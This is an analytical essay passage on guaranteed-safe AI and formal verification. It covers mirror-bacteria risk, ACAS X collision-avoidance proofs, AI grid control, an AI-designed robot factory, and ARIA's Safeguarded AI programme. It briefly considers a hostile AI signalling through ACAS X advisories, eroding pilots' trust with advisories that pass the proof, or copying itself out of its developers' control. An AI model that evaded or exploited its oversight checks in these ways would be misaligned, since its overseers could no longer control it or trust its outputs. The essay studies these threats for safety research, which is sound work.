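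In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They reasoned that a mirror bacterium would grow normally on nutrients that have no handedness, because chemistry works the same way in a mirror. But immune systems, predators and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, and the shapes would be reversed. According to the technical report, quoted in IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life*, interactions with natural organisms would be "profoundly altered". Most antibiotics would not work either. The organism might therefore still grow but escape much of what normally holds bacteria in check, which could push R above 1 in people, animals, plants and soil.

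According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most scientists who had considered the question had long thought mirror life would be harmless because it would interact little with us. Scientists later drew the opposite conclusion from much the same premise. Some had begun working towards mirror life, and many of them signed the warning after a fuller discussion. So although general principles can reveal a danger, people can misread them for decades.

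AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, reports that one scientist criticized the warning for saying too little about how the immune system could respond, how complex the causes of disease are, and how many drugs might help. It is also hard to know how fast mirror bacteria would grow in nature, where much of the food has the wrong handedness for them. These doubts about the size of the risk would justify making the organism only if they established that R stays below 1 everywhere it might go.

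Institutions have mostly responded with statements. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks, and a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main research funder only added the topic to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

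The warning about mirror bacteria supports Omohundro's approach more than it supports proofs about sequences. The scientists found reason to think that the usual checks on growth would fail, and recommended that nobody make the first cell. They did this without calculating how much harm one would do.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could use harmless replicators to test the claim that a coarse model can bound a replicator. One team would receive a general description of a self-copying program in a simulated world, or of a microbe in a sealed vessel, and state an upper bound on R. A second team, with AI to help it search, would look for conditions within an agreed range that push R higher. The experiment should run for many generations so that the replicator can evolve. Proponents would have a strong case if the bounds held and were below 1. If the bounds held only when they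 were far above 1, the models would be sound but useless for this purpose.

Drug companies could run a similar test on crystals. Chemists would use calculations to predict every stable crystal form of a new medicine before production began, and the companies would record how often an unpredicted form appeared later. We can't estimate that frequency from ritonavir alone.

Independent attackers could test the gate with a harmless sequence. They would get physical access to a signing machine and try to make it produce the sequence without a signature. Even if they failed repeatedly, regulators would need to know what share of the world's synthesis goes through such machines, since one machine without a gate can supply the first copy.

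## An aircraft system, a power grid and a robot factory: where the replies hold

A DNA synthesis gate is safe largely because it blocks anything nobody has approved, but one that blocked too much would also stop useful research. Proponents and critics of guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether any guarantee can account for the physics a model leaves out and still permit useful work. The answer depends on the system, and five questions help predict it.

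1. Are the system's outputs few and fixed?
2. Can the system make new substances or devices?
3. Does harm have to pass through a quantity in the model?
4. Can small effects multiply?
5. Is there time to recover?

### ACAS X: advice to pilots

ACAS X, a US Federal Aviation Administration system, advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. It can issue 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more", plus a signal that no action is needed. It never tells a pilot to turn. Its designers computed the advice in advance with an optimizer that penalised near-collisions heavily and alerts slightly, and stored the resulting scores in a large table.

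Even a hostile AI in the system's place would have only 17 possible outputs, so it could convey only about four bits per message, and it could not make anything.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out when each advisory is safe and checked the proofs by computer. They count it as a near-collision if another aircraft, the "intruder", comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their main assumptions are:

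- Both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, at constant speed.
- The intruder's vertical speed does not change.
- The pilot starts to comply within five seconds, or three if the system has strengthened its advice.
- The pilot then changes vertical speed with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or a third for strengthened advice.

Within those limits the pilot may do anything, including accelerate the wrong way before reacting or climb faster than the system asked. The proof covers every such path without giving any of them a probability. If the advice is to climb, the worst case is the lowest path the pilot could take. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t,

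|r − vt| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100

Here r is the horizontal distance at the start, v is the speed at which the aircraft approach each other, and h is the intruder's starting height above the pilot's aircraft, in feet and seconds. H(t) is the minimum height the pilot's aircraft can have climbed, relative to the intruder, by time t. So the intruder must always be either far enough away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the pilot's aircraft.

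The model leaves out engines and turbulence, but a collision requires two aircraft to be in the same place, so an engine fault can cause a collision only by changing an aircraft's position or speed. As long as the aircraft can still accelerate as strongly as the proof assumes, the proof holds whatever happens in the engine. The missing physics affects the proof only through a few assumptions like this one, which engineers can check by measurement.

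The assumption that pilots obey advisories is harder to guarantee. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had received an advisory to climb from TCAS, an older system, and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller. They obeyed the controller and descended, while the other aircraft was descending on a TCAS advisory. Pilots who get too many needless alerts may also stop obeying them, and an AI could cause that problem using only advisories that pass the proof.

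### What the proof found in the real table

Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice in a 2014 version of the table. They checked 4,461,600 head-on situations, and in 44,306 of them, about 1%, the advice failed the proof's conditions. In 11,524 of those, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

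In one example, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approach each other at 200 feet a second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The intruder starts 600 feet higher and descends 500 feet in that time. A pilot who keeps climbing at 1,980 feet a minute gains 660 feet and passes 560 feet above the intruder. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. A pilot who levels off at once gains only about 70 feet, and the intruder passes about 30 feet overhead unless the system changes its advice in time. The designers had independently found this problem through simulation.

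Many of the failures arose by design, because ACAS X sometimes starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if necessary. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore proved a second condition in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the collision. They then checked all 648 billion situations stored in a newer table, which took a cluster of computers about eight days.

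| Condition | Situations where the advice failed but a provably safe alternative existed |
|---|---|
| Each advisory must be safe even if the pilot follows it forever | About 15 billion |
| A later advisory may correct it | 32 million to 899 million |

The researchers applied the stricter condition only to the 196 billion situations with no earlier alert. The looser condition is good evidence that a guarantee can become much less restrictive and stay sound. But the count still depends heavily on what pilots do. With a five-second delay, it is 32 million if the aircraft barely changes its vertical speed before the pilot responds, and 899 million if it can accelerate at half the strength of gravity.

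The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and covered only the stored situations, not those between them, where ACAS X interpolates. So the researchers proved that certain advice is safe in certain regions, but not that ACAS X always gives such advice.

Later work removed some of these restrictions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game between two independent players, so the intruder no longer has to fly straight. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) makes it easier to carry a proof over when engineers rewrite the safety condition, though it notes that the underlying models still make assumptions about factors such as the pilot's reaction time.

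Researchers have also studied neural networks that do the same job in ACAS Xu, a version for drones. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, reports that researchers have verified about 50 properties of these networks. One is that the network does not raise an alert about a distant and much slower intruder. This is much weaker than a proof that the network prevents collisions, which requires following the effects of many decisions in a row.

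ACAS X is the best of the three cases for proponents, but it provides little evidence about physics that a model leaves out. The counterexamples all involve positions and speeds, which the designers' own model also included.

### A power grid: voltage, frequency and load

An AI that controls a grid might set the output of power stations and batteries, and when cars charge. It has far more outputs than ACAS X, but each is a number that hardware can keep within a fixed range.

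Grid operators watch three main quantities. *Voltage* that is too high or too low damages equipment. *Load*, the power that flows through a line, heats the line and can make it sag or fail. *Frequency*, the number of times a second that the current alternates, falls when people use more power than the generators supply. After a sudden shortfall, it initially changes at the rate

df/dt = −f₀P / 2E

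where f₀ is the normal frequency, P the shortfall and E the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. Suppose f₀ is 50 hertz, E is 200 gigawatt-seconds and a 2-gigawatt power station fails. The frequency falls by a quarter of a hertz each second and reaches 49 hertz after about four seconds if nothing responds. A battery that reacts within a second can prevent this, but a person in a control room can't.

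Limits on these quantities can protect people from effects that nobody modelled. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of several generators, Britain's grid frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. Some commuter trains shut down because the frequency had dropped below 49 hertz, and many could not restart until a technician arrived. A grid model would be unlikely to include the trains' software, but a controller that kept the frequency above 49 hertz would still have protected the trains.

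One failure on a power grid can cause others. Suppose three lines each carry 80 megawatts and can carry at most 110. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each, so they fail too. Operators prevent this by keeping enough spare capacity to absorb the loss of any one line, which limits the three lines to 220 megawatts in total instead of 330. This guarantee leaves a third of the capacity unused, a tradeoff operators routinely accept. The cascade also spreads through load, so the model can represent it.

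Other harms bypass all three quantities or hide in their averages:

- *Mechanical damage.* In 1970 and 1971, a turbine shaft at the Mohave power station in Nevada failed twice. Electrical oscillations slower than the grid's normal 60 hertz had matched the rate at which the shaft naturally twisted. A model with a rigid shaft and average electrical quantities leaves this out. An AI that adjusts thousands of batteries several times a second could cause similar oscillations by accident.
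- *Fire.* In 2018, a worn hook on a Californian power line broke in high winds and started a fire that killed 85 people. A controller can keep voltage, frequency and load normal while it leaves an old line switched on in a storm.
- *Intrusion.* Grid connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet, as Dalrymple notes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). A proof about the controller does not stop an attacker from sending false commands to a substation.

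Designers can reduce the first danger by limiting how fast the AI changes its settings, and the second by adding weather and the age of each line to the model. Both remedies require someone to have foreseen the danger. Still, engineers have more than a century of experience with grids, and an AI that only adjusts existing equipment is unlikely to create many entirely new dangers. That would change if the AI also chose the equipment or wrote the software that runs on it.

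### What ARIA planned and what it has done

Power grids were among the main examples when ARIA launched Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) lists balancing a grid and optimising clinical trials among the jobs where the gatekeeper would supervise other AI systems. ARIA also planned demonstrations in transport and telecommunications. It set aside £5.4m for around ten teams in the first phase, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

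*ARIA SAGEflex* describes one of the projects, which aims to use many learning agents to coordinate flexible electricity use. It cites an estimate that this could save $270bn in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040, but notes that grid operators won't adopt the agents without safety guarantees. So in this field, a guarantee could make an application possible, not just restrict it.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18m plan to fund a non-profit to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped the programme's second round of physical applications, while letting existing projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

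In the May 2026 programme thesis, Ammann moves the £18m to verification tools and leaves energy and other physical systems until the tools mature. The programme ends in 2027. Ammann also writes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, and proposes *neural certificates* instead. For example, an AI could search for a function V of the grid's state that behaves like stored energy and never increases while the network is in control. If every dangerous state has a V above 10 and the grid starts at 6, it can never reach one. A small trusted program checks the function, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But a certificate for a model that treats the turbine shaft as rigid would not have prevented the shaft failure at Mohave.

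By autumn 2026, some of the theory projects had closed, including one led by Kosoy, while others continued, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Funding for cybersecurity was open. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. But ARIA had not announced a guaranteed AI controller running a working grid.

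This doesn't show that such a controller is impossible. ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology than in physical systems. Earlier evidence also supports the new focus. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. But the shift leaves the dispute about physical systems without the test ARIA had planned.

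### A robot factory designed by an advanced AI

In a review of davidad's plan, a critic asked how anyone could prove the safety of a "superhumanly efficient" factory that an advanced AI designs to make robots. The critic considered this a minimal example of what a useful AI must be able to do, and found it "quite implausible" that the plan could handle it. The three replies fare differently at each stage.

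An AI that designs a robot with 1,000 parts, picking each from 16 options, makes a 4,000-bit choice, compared with about four bits for an ACAS X advisory. Proving that only one design is correct is therefore hopeless in practice. The second reply is the most useful here. Designers can require standard parts in isolated layers, and a verifier can check that the machines withstand every permitted load.

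The AI could still improve the layout and the schedule, so such a factory might be much better than today's. But some of the best designs might get their efficiency from interactions that the layers forbid, as Thompson's circuit did. The verifier could not approve those designs until people extended the model.

**Materials.** Physics limits the energy in a known amount of fuel, and firebreaks between small stores of batteries can keep one fire from spreading. The first reply also helps if laboratories measure how much ordinary materials vary. It fails when the AI proposes a new adhesive whose vapour might harm the workers, because physical laws alone do not determine what is toxic. Refusing every untested material would make the factory safer, but it could then advance only as fast as the laboratory tested new ones.

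The third reply works well on the factory floor. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second and the arm takes half a second to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so a sensor that stops the arm must detect the person more than 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. The calculation holds whatever the AI's goals or plans, as long as the AI cannot override the stop circuit. The calculation covers blows from the arm, but not fumes or a fire, where stopping the arm may not help.

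Finished robots then go to homes and workplaces that the factory's model leaves out. Engineers can limit a robot's strength and speed. An arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms moving at half a metre a second carries only a quarter of a joule, too little for a serious blow. But the same arm can turn on a gas stove, much as the weak radio signal closed the tank's valve.

Errors can also multiply at this stage. If a flaw in one design appears only after a year of use, a million robots may have it by then. Robots that could build more robots would be worse, because if their number doubled every month, one robot would become more than 4,000 in a year. People could prevent this growth by controlling a part the robots can't make, such as computer chips, much as they could control DNA synthesis.

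ARIA is funding early research on how to verify physical objects. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists eleven projects, including one on markers printed deep inside a component that prove where it came from. Such a marker could show that a robot contains the approved part, but not that the part is safe in somebody's kitchen.

The five questions now have the following answers.

| Question | ACAS X | AI control of a grid | AI-designed robot factory |
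|---|---|---|---|
| Few, fixed outputs? | Yes, 17 | Many, each within a fixed range | No |
| New substances or devices? | No | No, unless it chooses equipment or writes software | Yes |
| Must harm pass through a modelled quantity? | Yes, for collisions | Yes, for most blackouts; no, for fires and some mechanical damage | Yes, for blows from machines; no, for toxic materials and most harm from finished robots |
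| Can small effects multiply? | Hardly, since an encounter is soon over | Yes, mostly through load | Yes, through copied flaws and possibly self-copying robots |
| Time to recover? | Usually, if the pilot responds within seconds | Yes, with automatic backups | Often in the factory; much less certain after delivery |

A bad answer does not always rule out a guarantee. It may mean that people have to restrict the AI, for example by letting it run the factory but not choose its materials. The critic would then ask how much of the factory's advantage is left, which nobody has measured.

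### The dispute over scope

Proponents can answer that the robot factory is an unfair test. In the 2025 reply to critics, Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood fields, not as a full solution to AI risk. Aircraft advice clearly belongs to such a field, and so does much of grid control. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann acknowledges that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still hard.

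The commenter who asked for a demonstration project objects that advocates change the scope to suit the argument. They say the approach is for "well-understood closed domains" when they discuss feasibility, but when they argue for its importance, they say the world needs rigorous guarantees for present or near-future AI in general. The commenter grants that the two claims often come from different advocates.

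The complaint has some force even against Ammann alone. Ammann's reply aims at AI that might manipulate people, copy itself out of its developers' control or carry out its own research, and a verified grid controller does not stop a different AI from doing those things. davidad's original plan was more ambitious, since it was meant to help end the period of acute risk from AI. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the approach can handle something like the factory.

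Ammann replies that verified infrastructure would leave a dangerous AI, or a person using one, with less to attack. The 2026 thesis relies more on this argument because Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The argument is a good reason to verify bounded systems, but how much protection verification gives depends on the attack. Suppose engineers secure 90 of a grid's 100 substations. If the damage grows in proportion to the number of substations an attacker controls, securing those 90 prevents up to 90% of it. But if one substation is enough to bring down the grid, the attacker can use one of the other ten.
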